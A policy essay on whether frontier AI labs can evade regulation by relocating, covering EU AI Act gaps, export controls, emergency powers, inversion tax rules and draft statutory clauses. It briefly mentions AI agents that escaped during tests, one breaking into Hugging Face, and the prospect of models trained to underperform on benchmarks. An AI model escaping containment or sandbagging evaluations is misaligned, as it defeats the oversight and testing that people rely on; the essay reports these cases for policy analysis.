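The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their Article 55 duties. OpenAI and Anthropic had already voluntarily handed over documents about the summer's incidents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent both companies formal requests (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). In November the Commission also asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the labs had changed since.

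Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could open that month or in January, and the European Commission replied that it had so far only requested information (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Four months after its enforcement powers began, the Commission had not fined any lab under the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models or publicly ordered one to withdraw a model.

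Part of the delay may come from having to check what the labs say. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter to EU leaders, which points out that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations. The signatories, who include the computer scientist Stuart Russell, want the EU to be able to verify claims about training compute and test results. They also ask the Commission to use all its powers in turn, up to fines and removal from the market.

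American pressure may also limit enforcement. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies. The Commission still fined Google €2.95 billion in September for abusing its position in online advertising, and in December it fined Elon Musk's social network X €120 million. Later that month the State Department barred Thierry Breton, a former commissioner, from entering the United States. Threats have not stopped enforcement, but they could affect the size or timing of fines, and outsiders would struggle to detect that. According to a Financial Times report covered in Uuk's newsletter, EU officials hope for more cooperation now that Democrats have won both chambers of Congress.

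### Models that stay inside the company

A legal problem could matter more than the political one, because Article 2 of the Act excludes research, testing and development before a provider places a model on the market or puts it into service. The agents escaped during tests, so several lawyers doubt that the Act covers the incidents. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

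The Commission has some textual basis for overseeing how labs manage risk during development. Article 55 covers risks that stem from a model's "development", and the Code of Practice calls for labs to assess risk throughout a model's life. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a memorandum from the safety organisation Apollo Research, treats these duties during development as part of the rules for models that the Act already covers. On that reading, a lab that sells a model in Europe must be able to show that it managed the risks while building it. The argument is much weaker for a model that the lab tests but never sells.

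The exclusion does not extend to "testing in real world conditions", but the Act uses that phrase to mean a planned trial outside the laboratory to gather data on how a system performs. An accidental escape in which an agent breaks into Hugging Face fits that description badly, even though the agent is acting in the real world.

Labs also use models before releasing them, for instance to write code for the next model. Pistillo finds several ways the Act might cover this. The Act covers an AI system, meaning a model together with the software that lets it act, if the provider supplies it for its "own use in the Union", if someone based there uses it at work, or if people there use its output. A San Francisco lab that gave its Dublin engineers an unreleased coding agent could meet all three tests.

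However, the Article 55 duties attach to models, and the Act covers a general-purpose model only once its provider places it on the market. Pistillo's answer relies on Recital 97, part of the explanatory text that precedes the articles. Under the recital, a model counts as placed on the market if its provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. The exception is a model used for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. The lab would argue that its coding agent falls under this exception, but the Commission could reply that the agent is building the next product.

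Another exception covers models that a provider develops and uses solely for scientific research. A lab could hardly rely on it for a model that it later sold, but it might for one built only to speed up its own research. Amodei's proposed waiting period is meant for that second kind of model.

Pistillo's routes all require some connection to Europe. If the lab used the agent only in San Francisco and kept the results there, none of them would apply, though California's SB 53 would.

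### Restructuring to fall outside the Act

A company can also arrange its business so that the Act covers less of it. In *Red Teaming AI Policy*, Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025) study conduct that obeys the letter of the Act but defeats its purpose. They sort this conduct by whether the company escapes the Act entirely, qualifies for an exemption or lands in a category with lighter duties. Because the Act was new, they found little documented avoidance and reason mostly from older cases. Chrysler, for example, designed a small car in 2001 to count as a light truck under American environmental rules.

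A company could escape the Act entirely by running its AI outside Europe and having a person there use the output to make decisions about Europeans. A recruitment firm might manage this, although the recitals extend the Act to output that a company intends for use in the EU. This would not help a lab that wants Europeans to talk to its chatbot.

The research exemption is a more realistic way for a frontier lab to avoid the rules. The line between research and product work is blurred, and the same team often does both. Yew and colleagues expect some companies to label work as research knowing that its results may reach commercial products. The open-source exemption helps labs less because it does not remove the duties for systemic risk.

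A lab might also try to qualify for lighter rules by staying below 10²⁵ operations. Suppose it trains a model with 10²⁷ operations in Texas, uses it only internally, and sells Europeans a smaller model trained on the larger one's answers. The smaller model could have many of the same abilities. But the Commission's guidelines count the computing used to generate training data, and the Commission can put the smaller model in the stricter category because of its abilities, whatever the total. That would require good tests, and Yew and colleagues warn that a company could choose favorable benchmarks or train a model to underperform on them. Volkswagen similarly designed engines to run cleanly only during emissions tests.

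None of these methods requires a lab to change where it is incorporated, and a lab could not avoid the Act by doing so. The Act applies to whoever places the model on the European market, so a lab that moved its incorporation from Delaware to the Cayman Islands would still have the same European duties.

### What a lab loses by leaving Europe

Reincorporating therefore does less to free a lab from the European rules than from Delaware's corporate law or a federal statute that covers only American companies. These rules would still apply if the lab moved its staff and computers elsewhere, while most American state law would not. But the European rules would stop covering the lab's new models once it stopped offering them in Europe. The Commission could still collect fines for earlier violations if the lab had left money there.

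The value of the market also limits what the EU can demand. The lab with $20 billion in revenue, $4 billion of it from Europe, would rather pay for testing, paperwork and even a maximum fine of $600 million than lose the $4 billion every year. But if the EU admitted only labs that paused all training for six months, and the lab expected a pause to cost it a third of its sales elsewhere, obeying would cost it about $5.3 billion and it would do better to leave. Market access is therefore a good way to obtain duties that are cheap for the lab, as most testing and reporting duties are, but not to make a lab give up its lead over competitors.

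A home state has no such limit while the lab remains within its reach. An American lab could not escape an order to stop training by giving up its American customers. It would have to move its headquarters, staff and computers, which takes far longer than blocking those customers' accounts.

Labs would lose more by leaving if several governments acted together. A lab might give up Europe, but it would be much less willing to give up Europe, Britain, Japan and South Korea at once. The threat of losing access to Europe could also weaken, since European governments want to rely less on American AI, and a lab that has already lost their contracts has less reason to stay.

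## Judging whether a lab could leave

A home state loses its power over a lab that moves out of its reach, so anyone designing a safety rule has to judge how easily a lab could leave. A lab can reincorporate abroad, with or without moving its headquarters. It can also keep its charter and headquarters at home but train its models in foreign data centres, at sea or in orbit. Its staff can also resign and found a new company abroad. The table shows how each move would affect American authority.

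| Way of leaving | American powers that end | American powers that remain | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing the charter only | State company law; federal rules that name only companies organised under American law | Rules based on headquarters, staff, computers or sales; export controls; subpoenas served in California | Legal fees and a shareholder vote |
| Moving the headquarters too | Rules based on the principal place of business | Rules on training and selling in the US; export controls on existing weights; some authority over American citizens | Executives who must emigrate, and some who refuse |
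| Training in foreign data centres | Inspection without the host's consent; rules triggered by training in the US | Authority over the company and its managers, if the statute covers work abroad | Chips, electricity and dependence on the host government |
| Founding a new company abroad with former staff | Nearly all authority over the company | Trade-secret and export law on anything the staff take; chip controls | Starting without weights, code or much money |
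| Computing at sea or in orbit | Easy physical inspection | Authority over the owner, and over the ship or satellite if it is registered in the US | Very high for little computing power |

### What each move involves

A lab that moved only its incorporation abroad would probably save no tax. The United States would keep taxing the new foreign parent as an American company if the lab's shareholders ended up with at least 80 per cent of it and the group did no substantial business in the new country. Treasury rules define substantial business as having at least a quarter of the group's staff, pay, assets and income there. A lab listed in New York would also have to keep filing the same reports as an American company if Americans held most of its shares and its managers still ran it from California.

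Moving the headquarters can mean moving only a few dozen executives. Elon Musk announced in 2024 that SpaceX would move its head office from California to Texas, yet most researchers at xAI, which SpaceX later bought, still work in California. A move abroad is harder because executives and their families need visas. Executives who are American citizens would also remain under some American authority, since a federal court can subpoena citizens living abroad.

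Former staff who found a company abroad escape the home state's jurisdiction more completely than anyone else. Californian courts generally refuse to enforce agreements not to join a competitor, so a researcher can resign from a San Francisco lab and start work in Paris the next week. Researchers left Google DeepMind and Meta to found Mistral in Paris in 2023. Yann LeCun left Meta in 2025 to start AMI Labs there and raised about $1 billion. By comparison, Anthropic raised $30 billion in a single round in February 2026. A new company also starts without the weights or code of its founders' old employer. The old lab stays where it was, so the home state loses some experts but keeps its authority over the most capable models.

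Computers at sea would still come under some government's law. A ship on the high seas is under the jurisdiction of the country whose flag it flies, and a platform within 200 nautical miles of a coast is generally under the jurisdiction of the coastal state. In 2000 a company called HavenCo began renting out servers on Sealand, a wartime fort off the English coast, to customers who wanted to avoid national laws. It attracted few customers and went offline in 2008. Microsoft ran 864 servers on the seabed in British waters off Orkney from 2018 to 2020 to test their reliability. A frontier training run would need a larger installation, because it uses tens of thousands of chips or more.

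Putting its computers in orbit would give a lab even less legal protection. Under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, the state that registers a satellite keeps jurisdiction over it, and each state must authorise and supervise what its companies do in space. The start-up Starcloud launched a satellite carrying one Nvidia H100 chip in November 2025, and in January 2026 SpaceX asked American regulators for permission to launch up to a million satellites for computing. If SpaceX built them, inspectors could not visit them, but the American government could still order SpaceX, a company in Texas, to switch them off.

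### Why a full departure would be hard

A lab that wanted to be independent of Washington would have to move its chips, money, banking, intellectual property and staff abroad. Chips are one reason to think no American lab could do this against the government's will. Microsoft, Amazon and Google supply much of the labs' computing power and have most of their AI data centres in the United States. Moving the chips in those data centres abroad would be an export, and the factories that could make replacements depend on American technology.

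Raising money outside the United States would be nearly as difficult. Investors put about $340 billion of venture capital into American companies in 2025 and about $58 billion into European ones. A lab in conflict with the US government could also lose its bank, because almost every large international bank does business in the United States and would not risk that business for one customer. The lab might then struggle to pay salaries.

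The lab's most valuable possessions are its weights, its code and its unpublished methods. Researchers who left could remember some of the methods, but probably not enough to keep up with the labs that stayed. Copying the weights abroad in breach of an order would be a crime, and a powerful model that appeared there without a visible training run would expose the theft. The lab could not prepare in secret either, since it would have to coordinate hundreds or thousands of staff, and its cloud suppliers, banks and advisers would all know.

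Dan Toma (2026), a business consultant, reaches a similar conclusion from the European side in *You Can't Regulate Your Way to AI Sovereignty*. He argues that a government needs to control only one critical input to influence a company, and that "moving a company does not necessarily move its dependencies". By his figures, American companies supply around 70 per cent of Europe's cloud market, so a lab that moved to Vienna might end up renting cloud services from Microsoft again.

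If this is right, a threat to leave is a weak bargaining chip, and legislators can discount it. There are several objections, though.

A lab could move to Europe and keep renting data centres in Texas. This would take it out of reach of rules based on charter or headquarters, but American officials could still inspect the data centre or order the cloud company to cut the lab off.

Another argument that a lab could leave is that staff already leave American labs for foreign rivals, and Washington has not objected. The usual reply is that a few researchers joining Mistral attract little attention, while the departure of a whole lab would look like a national defeat and provoke a response. That is plausible but untested, because no American frontier lab has tried to leave.

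The American government has sometimes been lenient about chip exports, but this is weak evidence that a president would let a lab leave. The government allowed sales of H200 chips to China and approved large shipments to the Gulf. Those sales earn money for American companies, and officials can stop the next shipment if they change their minds. A lab's move abroad would bring no such profit and would be hard for officials to reverse.

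The objection about new hardware is harder to answer. Labs replace or add to their chips so quickly that in two or three years the location of today's computers will matter much less than the location of newer ones. A lab could therefore move abroad gradually, through new sites that each look like an ordinary business decision. The US government would still control the supply of chips, but to stop the move it would have to refuse a series of separate requests, some from allied countries, without any single dramatic event to justify doing so.

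The argument that a lab could not leave is therefore convincing for a sudden, complete departure that the government opposes. It is less convincing for a slow one, and in both cases it depends on officials wanting to keep the lab. A small country with a single frontier lab would have far less power to keep it, since it would control neither the chips nor the banks.

### Where the computers are

A 2025 survey of large AI computing clusters by the research group Epoch AI found about 75 per cent of their combined performance in the United States and about 15 per cent in China. It covered only an estimated 10 to 20 per cent of the world's total, so the true shares could be quite different. Toma also puts the American share of frontier AI computing at roughly three-quarters, but he counts what the United States controls, not just what is located there, and he gives no source. The difference matters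 because a data centre that Microsoft runs in Norway is under American control, but an American inspector cannot enter it without Norway's consent.

The Gulf has the most ambitious plans for computing outside the United States and China. OpenAI and the Emirati company G42 announced a one-gigawatt site in Abu Dhabi in May 2025, as part of a five-gigawatt campus, with the first 200 megawatts due in 2026. In Saudi Arabia, xAI and the state-backed company Humain plan a 500-megawatt site. So far the approvals have been much smaller than the plans. In November 2025 Washington allowed G42 and Humain 35,000 top-end chips each, which would use roughly 70 megawatts per company. OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, was designed for about 1,200 megawatts.

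The Gulf also carries risks that Texas does not. In March 2026, during the war with Iran, drone strikes damaged Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. A lab that moved its training to the Emirates to avoid American safety rules would still depend on American export licences, and the Emirati government could also switch off its computers.

### What labs threatened, and what they did

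Companies have often warned that regulation would drive AI developers away. In August 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have required safety plans and a way to shut models down, and wrote that it could lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, so the warning was never tested. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, in *AI regulation*, attribute the veto to companies that used international competition over AI to pressure him.

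California then passed the milder SB 53 in 2025, and the leading labs stayed. In September of that year, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI executives had discussed leaving California if the state blocked the company's restructuring. OpenAI denied any such plan. A month later it promised Attorney General Rob Bonta that it would keep its headquarters in the state, and Sam Altman wrote that he had told Bonta the company would not threaten to leave if sued.

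OpenAI's record in Europe is similar. After Altman withdrew his 2023 warning about leaving the EU, the company opened offices in Dublin, Paris, Brussels and Munich, and signed the Code of Practice. Gilad Abiri, a law professor, argues more generally that clear rules attract companies because uncertainty costs them more, and claims in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) that investment flows towards regulated markets. However, much of the research on regulation and innovation that he draws on concerns environmental rules, and a car maker that has to meet an emissions limit is in a different position from a lab that has to stop a training run.

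This history is a reason to doubt threats to leave over rules like SB 53, which cost little to follow. It is weak evidence about whether a lab would leave over a rule that could halt its most important work, because no lab has yet faced such a rule.

American labs have expanded abroad for other reasons. OpenAI opened its first foreign office in London in 2023 and said in February 2026 that the city would become its largest research hub outside the United States. Anthropic has had an office there since 2023. These offices make a later move easier, since a lab with several hundred researchers in London already has managers, leases and visa sponsorship there.

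The June 2026 export order gave other governments an argument for attracting labs. Toma reports that Austria urged the EU to explore drawing Anthropic into a stronger European presence, citing legal predictability as the attraction. Critics, by contrast, had long said that the AI Act would keep such companies out. No move has followed. Anthropic could also expand in Europe as Austria wanted without giving up its American charter or headquarters.

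### Companies that have moved

The best-documented recent move is by a much smaller company, Langdock, a Berlin start-up that sells businesses software for using other companies' AI models. In March 2025 its chief executive, Lennard Schmidt, said that moving to the United States was "still on the table", according to Tech.eu's *German AI startup Langdock mulls US move* (2025). In June 2026 it emerged that an American parent, Langdock Inc., already owned the whole business.

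Langdock then moved its parent company to Germany. Steiger's *Langdock wieder unter deutscher Flagge, aber wer kontrolliert das KI-Startup?* (2026) describes how a new German holding company bought all the shares in the German operating company from Langdock Inc. The operating company kept running the service as before. The change was only on paper, but Euronews' *Why this fast-growing German AI start-up is moving its parent company* (2026) reports that Langdock spent millions on it.

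Langdock says that founders and employees based in Europe hold 80 per cent of its shares. Martin Steiger, a Swiss lawyer, points out that the shares pass through two trust companies and that neither Langdock nor its founders seem to have made public who ultimately controls it. Langdock's main investors had been American, and Steiger could not tell what had become of their stakes. The service still runs mainly on American infrastructure, so American authorities could serve orders on its suppliers. *Gegen den Trend*, in Deutsche Wirtschafts Nachrichten, reports that Langdock plans to invest in its own data centre.

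Codesphere, a software company from Karlsruhe, has also replaced an American parent with a German one, with advice from the law firm YPOG. Lawyers call this a "reverse flip" because companies usually move in the other direction. Orrick's *U.S. Listings For German Scale-ups* (2026) explains that German start-ups often add a Delaware parent in early financing rounds, partly to attract American venture capital. Tax is also drawing larger companies to the United States. Skadden's *Coming to America* (2026) describes multinationals that are reconsidering the country as a home for their parent companies after changes to its international tax rules.

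China claimed authority over Manus, which makes AI agents, even after the company had moved its charter, headquarters and many of its people out of the country. The founders started the business in China, moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025 and cut most of its Chinese staff. Meta agreed to buy it that December for a reported $2 billion. Chinese regulators reviewed the sale and in April 2026 ordered the companies to undo it, although Manus was by then a Singaporean business on paper.

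### Regulation and evasion as a game

Lancieri and colleagues model the contest between governments and technology companies as a three-step game. First, a government decides whether to regulate a technology within its own borders. Companies then comply, leave the market or evade the rule by moving the activity to a country with lighter rules while still hoping to serve customers in the original one. Finally, the government either tolerates the evasion or extends its rule to conduct abroad. The players can repeat these steps until nobody gains by changing course.

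Google Books shows how a company can evade a law without relocating, by carrying out the regulated step elsewhere. Google scanned the books in the United States, where it could rely on fair use, and then offered the service to Europeans. European copyright law did not cover the copying because it took place outside the EU. A lab could do the same by training in a country without a testing rule.

The CLOUD Act, which Congress passed after the Microsoft dispute, is one of the paper's examples of the last step. According to the paper, evasion is fairly rare partly because companies know that governments can respond like this.

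In the international version of the game, governments also compete with one another. A company can share its gains with a country that offers light rules, through jobs and exports, and so encourage that country to keep them light. The authors' example is Ireland, which attracted technology companies with low taxes and light regulation while other EU countries bore some of the costs. Governments can answer by extending their own laws, by agreeing on common ones or by shutting foreign products out. How this ends depends on how far governments' preferences differ and how much companies lose by making separate versions:

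- Several local regimes coexist, as with consumer protection law, because adapting a product is cheap.
- Governments harmonise their rules, as they partly did in competition policy.
- Companies adopt one strict regime everywhere. Apple put USB-C sockets on iPhones worldwide after the EU required them.
- The market fragments, and companies leave some countries. Google and Meta left China over its requirements.

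For AI, the authors predict fragmented regulation with occasional bursts of cooperation. They argue that governments care too much about leading in AI to accept another country's rules, but that the cost of separate regimes will push friendly countries, such as the United States and the EU members, to align some of their rules. They expect broad international harmonisation only if governments come to agree that AI threatens humanity. They also warn that companies may play governments off against each other until safety rules weaken everywhere.

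Later events have partly confirmed this. Europe, South Korea and several US states have passed different laws, and the US government has objected to European enforcement. But the duties that California, New York and the EU place on frontier labs overlap a good deal, so the rules are not completely fragmented.

The paper's reasoning about costs suggests that frontier labs are harder to move than most digital businesses. It argues that evasion costs little for a company that delivers its products over the internet, and much more for one that relies on large physical assets, which a state can seize. A lab fits both descriptions, since it can serve a chatbot to California from anywhere but needs whole buildings of computers to train it. The paper predicted that the chip shortage would ease and data would become the main constraint. If chips and electricity remain scarce, as the disputes over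 export controls suggest, a lab's need for them will continue to limit where it can move.

Their definition of evasion also leaves out a lab that moves away and uses its models only for its own research, with no customers to keep. The only governments that could then stop it are those of its new host country, its suppliers' countries and any former home state that kept legal authority over it.

### One lab weighs its options

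Suppose a lab incorporated in Delaware has revenue of $30 billion a year and 5,000 staff, 4,000 of them in San Francisco. It rents two gigawatts of computing power, 1.8 of them in the United States, at $10 billion per gigawatt a year. Congress then passes a safety law. Testing and reporting cost the lab $200 million a year, and a compulsory wait before it may use each new model internally costs it a tenth of its revenue, or $3 billion, for a total of $3.2 billion a year.

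Turning the parent into an Irish company and changing nothing else might cost $100 million in fees and administration. If the law covered only companies organised under American law, the move would pay for itself in under two weeks. If it also covered companies with their principal place of business in the United States, as the earlier sample clause does, the lab would save nothing, and its position under the export rules might get worse.

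Suppose instead that the lab makes a full move, with its technology owned in Ireland. The American company sells its weights, code and other intellectual property to the new Irish parent for their market value of $100 billion. At 21 per cent, federal corporate tax could reach $21 billion. If the lab pays for both the old and the new computers during a one-year changeover, the extra rent comes to $18 billion. If half the San Francisco staff agree to emigrate for a bonus of $2 million each, that adds $4 billion, and the lab loses the other 2,000 people. The total is $43 billion, which would take more than 13 years to recover at a saving of $3.2 billion a year. This estimate leaves out any loss of customers or technical lead, and assumes that officials let the weights leave the country and that somebody can supply 1.8 gigawatts of chips in Europe.

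A cheaper plan falls between these two. The lab could reincorporate in Ireland, send 50 executives to run the company from Dublin, and do its next training run in Norway, while its researchers stayed in San Francisco. The extra cost might be a few hundred million dollars, since the lab needed new computers somewhere anyway. A new model trained in Norway and used only internally could then fall outside the sample clause, even though its designers never left California. Congress could close this gap by also covering any company whose staff in the United States do a substantial part of the work on a frontier model. To avoid that, the lab would have to move its researchers, which is most of the difficulty of a full departure.

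This calculation changes if the law is much stricter. If an order to stop training indefinitely would destroy $200 billion of the lab's value, it would be worth spending $43 billion to leave. A home state that wants the power to give such an order therefore needs legal means of keeping the lab, because the cost of moving would not be enough.

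## Keeping legal hold of a lab that tries to leave

No American statute forbids an AI lab from leaving the country. A president who wanted to stop one would have to use laws that Congress wrote for other purposes, and no president is publicly known to have used them against a company that was only moving itself abroad. Congress did write a tax rule specifically for companies that move.

| Power | Legal test | Speed | Main weakness | Used on a company moving itself? |
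|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export licences | A controlled item, or one named in a letter, leaves the country or reaches a foreign person | Hours | Little effect on staff who leave or on chips already abroad | No |
| IEEPA, the emergency powers act | A declared emergency over a threat from abroad, and a foreign interest in the property | A day | Exempts informational materials and travel | No |
| Review of foreign takeovers | A foreign person gains control of an American business, or certain smaller stakes | Up to about four months | Misses most moves that leave ownership unchanged | No |
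| Section 7874 of the tax code | The old shareholders still own at least 60 or 80 per cent | Automatic | Affects only tax | Yes, often |

### Export licences

*Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that a president could, and probably would, block a frontier lab's departure using existing powers, without a vote in Congress. It points out that moving a chip out of the United States is an export even if its owner stays the same.

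Current export rules would do little by themselves to stop a lab from moving to Ireland. A lab can send its chips there without a licence, and BIS no longer has a general control on model weights. To stop the move, BIS would have to send the lab a letter like the one Anthropic received in June 2026. The new letter would have a firmer legal basis than the June one, because copying weights to Dublin is plainly an export.

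Letters work less well against a lab that moves gradually, so a limit on the total it can move abroad would work better there. The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule set such a limit by requiring American cloud companies that held its broadest approval to keep at least half of their AI computing in the United States.

### Emergency economic powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 lets a president who has declared a national emergency block transactions and freeze property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. The emergency must involve an "unusual and extraordinary" threat that comes at least substantially from outside the United States. A president can declare the emergency and sign the order on the same day, and anyone who wilfully breaks the order can go to prison for up to 20 years.

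A lab could hardly move abroad without making some transaction that the Act covers, such as transferring its property to an Irish company or renting computers from a Norwegian one. Being incorporated in the United States would not protect it. In 2001 the Treasury froze the assets of the Global Relief Foundation, a charity incorporated in Illinois, and a federal appeals court held the next year that foreigners' beneficial interest in the assets was enough to bring them under the Act. Redwood Research expects that a freeze would cripple a lab, partly because banks and cloud suppliers that helped it would also be breaking the law.

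The Act requires a foreign threat, which may be difficult to establish if a lab leaves because it dislikes an American safety law. The cause is then domestic, so the government would have to argue that the threat lies in what other states could do with the lab afterwards. That is easier to argue if the lab moves to the Gulf than if it moves to Dublin. Courts have read the requirement generously, so the government would probably win this point. The Supreme Court ruled in February 2026 that the Act does not authorise tariffs, but a ban on transactions is much closer to its wording.

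The Act also denies the president any power to regulate, directly or indirectly, the export of "informational materials". Congress added this exception in 1988 and widened it in 1994 to cover every format, including films and CD-ROMs. In 2020 the Trump administration used IEEPA to ban new downloads of the Chinese-owned video app TikTok, and said it was regulating business dealings rather than videos. Federal judges in Washington and Pennsylvania blocked the ban, partly because the videos were informational materials, which the Act bars the president from regulating even indirectly.

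A lab could make the same argument about its weights, which are a file of numbers. The government would reply that people run weights rather than read or watch them. No court has decided the question. The exception leaves out exports that the government already controls on certain security grounds, so a president would have a better case if BIS had put the weights under an export control first. A second exception protects ordinary travel, so IEEPA could block the lab's money but couldn't stop its researchers from traveling.

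### Review of foreign takeovers

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies led by the Treasury, reviews deals that would give a foreign person control of an American business. Since a 2018 reform, it can also review some smaller stakes in companies with critical technology (Zhou 2026, *The Meta-Manus deal*). The president can block a deal if there is credible evidence that the foreign owner might harm national security and other laws would not be adequate to protect it.

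CFIUS can reopen a deal that has already closed, though the results may take years. According to an analysis by a Chinese disputes lawyer, published by the legal directory Chambers, the United States ordered TikTok's owner, ByteDance, in August 2020 to sell a business it had bought in 2017. American investors took majority control only in early 2026, after Congress passed a separate law to force the sale.

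A lab that reincorporated abroad would often fall outside CFIUS review. CFIUS regulations do not normally treat a company as foreign if Americans ultimately own most of its shares, so a lab that reincorporated in Ireland and kept its mostly American shareholders would have no foreign buyer to examine. CFIUS would have a role if the lab gave control to a foreign investor, such as a Gulf investment fund.

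CFIUS has dealt once with a company changing where it was incorporated, but that company was moving into the United States. In 2018 Broadcom, a chipmaker then incorporated in Singapore, tried to buy its American rival Qualcomm while planning to reincorporate in the United States, which could have ended CFIUS's jurisdiction over the purchase. CFIUS ordered Broadcom to give five business days' notice before any step towards the move. The Treasury then accused Broadcom of ignoring the order, and President Trump blocked the purchase weeks before the move took effect.

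### What tax law does about paper moves

In the late 1990s and early 2000s, several American companies, including the manufacturers Tyco and Ingersoll-Rand, moved their tax residence to Bermuda without moving their managers, a move lawyers call an inversion. Congress responded in 2004 with section 7874 of the tax code, which applies when a foreign company acquires substantially all of an American company's property and the combined group does no substantial business in the foreign company's home country. The outcome then depends on what percentage of the new parent the American company's former shareholders own because of their old shares.

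Suppose an American lab worth $60 billion combines with an Irish company under a new Irish parent, and all the shareholders receive shares in the parent.

| Value of the Irish company | Share held by the lab's old shareholders | Result |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 86 per cent | The parent is American for federal tax |
| $20 billion | 75 per cent | The parent is foreign, but the group pays extra tax |
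| $60 billion | 50 per cent | Section 7874 does not apply |

The lab needs a partner worth more than $15 billion to get below the 80 per cent threshold, and one worth more than $40 billion to get below 60 per cent. Between the two thresholds, the group cannot use past losses or most tax credits to reduce the tax on gains from moving assets out over the next ten years, and senior executives can owe a special tax on their share awards.

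Companies largely stopped moving to Bermuda on their own and looked for merger partners instead. The medical device maker Medtronic became Irish in 2015 by merging with a smaller company, Covidien. Medtronic's existing shareholders kept about 70 per cent of the combined company, its managers stayed in Minnesota, and it paid its executives' special tax. Other companies shrank themselves on paper by paying large dividends before a merger, or chose partners whose value was mostly cash. Under Treasury rules from 2014 onwards, officials had to disregard those dividends and that cash when comparing the merging companies' sizes.

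The drug maker Pfizer planned a $160 billion merger with Allergan, an Irish company, that would have left Pfizer's shareholders with about 56 per cent of the combined company. In April 2016 the Treasury announced that it would disregard shares a foreign partner had issued in recent purchases of American companies. Allergan had grown through such purchases, so the share held by Pfizer's shareholders would have risen above 60 per cent for tax purposes, and the companies abandoned the merger within two days. Large inversions have been rare since then. The Treasury's rules are part of the reason, but Congress also cut the corporate tax rate from 35 to 21 per cent in 2017, which removed much of the incentive to leave.

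A safety law could not copy that second step without weakening the duties it imposes, but it could copy the way section 7874 works. Under that section, a company can move but does not get the tax benefit. The section applies by arithmetic, so no official has to decide anything about a particular company. It became law in October 2004, but Congress backdated it to cover moves made after 4 March 2003, so companies gained nothing by hurrying out while the bill was pending.

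### Clauses that follow the lab

The sample clause given earlier already keeps a company's duties alive for any model that it began to train while it was American. A lab could get round that paragraph by selling the weights, or by using the old model to make a new one. These further paragraphs would close most of the gaps:

> 6. The duties for a model also cover any model made by further training its weights or trained mainly on its answers.
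> 7. A foreign company that acquires substantially all of a covered company's AI business counts as organised under American law for ten years if the covered company's former owners hold at least 60 per cent of the foreign company.
> 8. A company's principal place of business is where the people who decide on training, security and release usually work, wherever its board meets.
> 9. Anyone who acquires the weights of a covered model takes on the duties for it. The previous holder stays liable until the new one has appointed an agent in the United States and posted a bond.
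> 10. A company that meets (a) or (b) must give the government 60 days' notice before it moves its principal place of business abroad or sends a frontier model's weights to a country where it has not kept them before.
> 11. The chief executive and the head of security must certify each year that the company has met its duties. Each is personally liable for breaches during their time in office, wherever they or the company later move.

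Paragraph 7 uses the lower threshold from tax law. A lab that moved abroad only on paper, with the same shareholders, would still be covered, as would one that merged with a much smaller foreign company. A merger of equals would fall outside the paragraph, as it does in tax law, and Congress would have to rely on the other paragraphs.

Paragraph 8 guards against companies escaping jurisdiction by holding board meetings abroad. British tax law has long based a company's residence on where its central management and control is. In *De Beers v Howe* (1906) the House of Lords held that a diamond company registered and headquartered in South Africa was resident in Britain because its directors controlled it from London. Companies learned to avoid this test by flying their directors elsewhere for meetings. A test that follows the people who approve training runs is harder to evade this way, though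 it would still need the addition suggested earlier, which covers any company whose American staff do a substantial part of the work.

American courts usually let the buyer of a company's assets avoid its liabilities, unless the buyer is really the same business under another name. Paragraph 9 reverses this rule for model weights. There is a precedent in labour law, *Golden State Bottling v. NLRB* (1973), in which the Supreme Court upheld an order requiring the buyer of a bottling business to reinstate a worker the seller had illegally dismissed, because the buyer had known about the case. Because a buyer in Hangzhou could ignore an American order, the seller stays liable until there is a bond to collect from.

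Weights can cross the Atlantic in hours, so the notice in paragraph 10 gives BIS time to send a letter and the president time to consider IEEPA. The notice does not itself block a transfer. It covers only the first transfer to each country, because labs constantly copy weights to foreign data centres they already use. American competition law similarly requires companies to report large mergers and normally wait 30 days before completing them.

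Paragraph 11 works because a person's nationality does not change when their company's does. In *Blackmer v. United States* (1932), the Supreme Court upheld fines on an American oil executive who had moved to France and ignored U.S. subpoenas. The government could collect because he still owned property in the United States. A foreign chief executive who left would be much harder to reach, since extradition usually requires the conduct to be a crime in both countries, and failing to certify a safety plan rarely is. An executive who signed a certificate in California that proved false would still have committed an offence there.

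### How China undid the sale of Manus

China has gone further than the United States with the AI company Manus. The business began in a Beijing company founded in 2022, and its founders added a Singapore company, Butterfly Effect, around 2023. The Chinese government took no public action when the founders moved the headquarters to Singapore in mid-2025.

The sale prompted the Chinese government to intervene. Meta announced on 29 December 2025 that it was buying Manus, and said that no Chinese owners would remain and that Manus would stop operating in China. On 8 January, China Daily reported, the Chinese commerce ministry said it would examine whether the purchase complied with the rules on export control, technology trade and overseas investment. In March the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency, summoned the founders Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao to Beijing,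 questioned them and told them not to leave the country, according to Bloomberg's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026). According to the Chambers analysis, the *Wall Street Journal* described this as guidance rather than a formal exit ban, and the ministry said it knew nothing about it.

On 27 April the NDRC prohibited the purchase and ordered the parties to undo it. Xinhua's *China announces decision ordering revocation of Manus acquisition deal* (2026) carries the official announcement, which gives no reasons. Meta replied that the deal had "complied fully with applicable law", according to the Associated Press's *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026).

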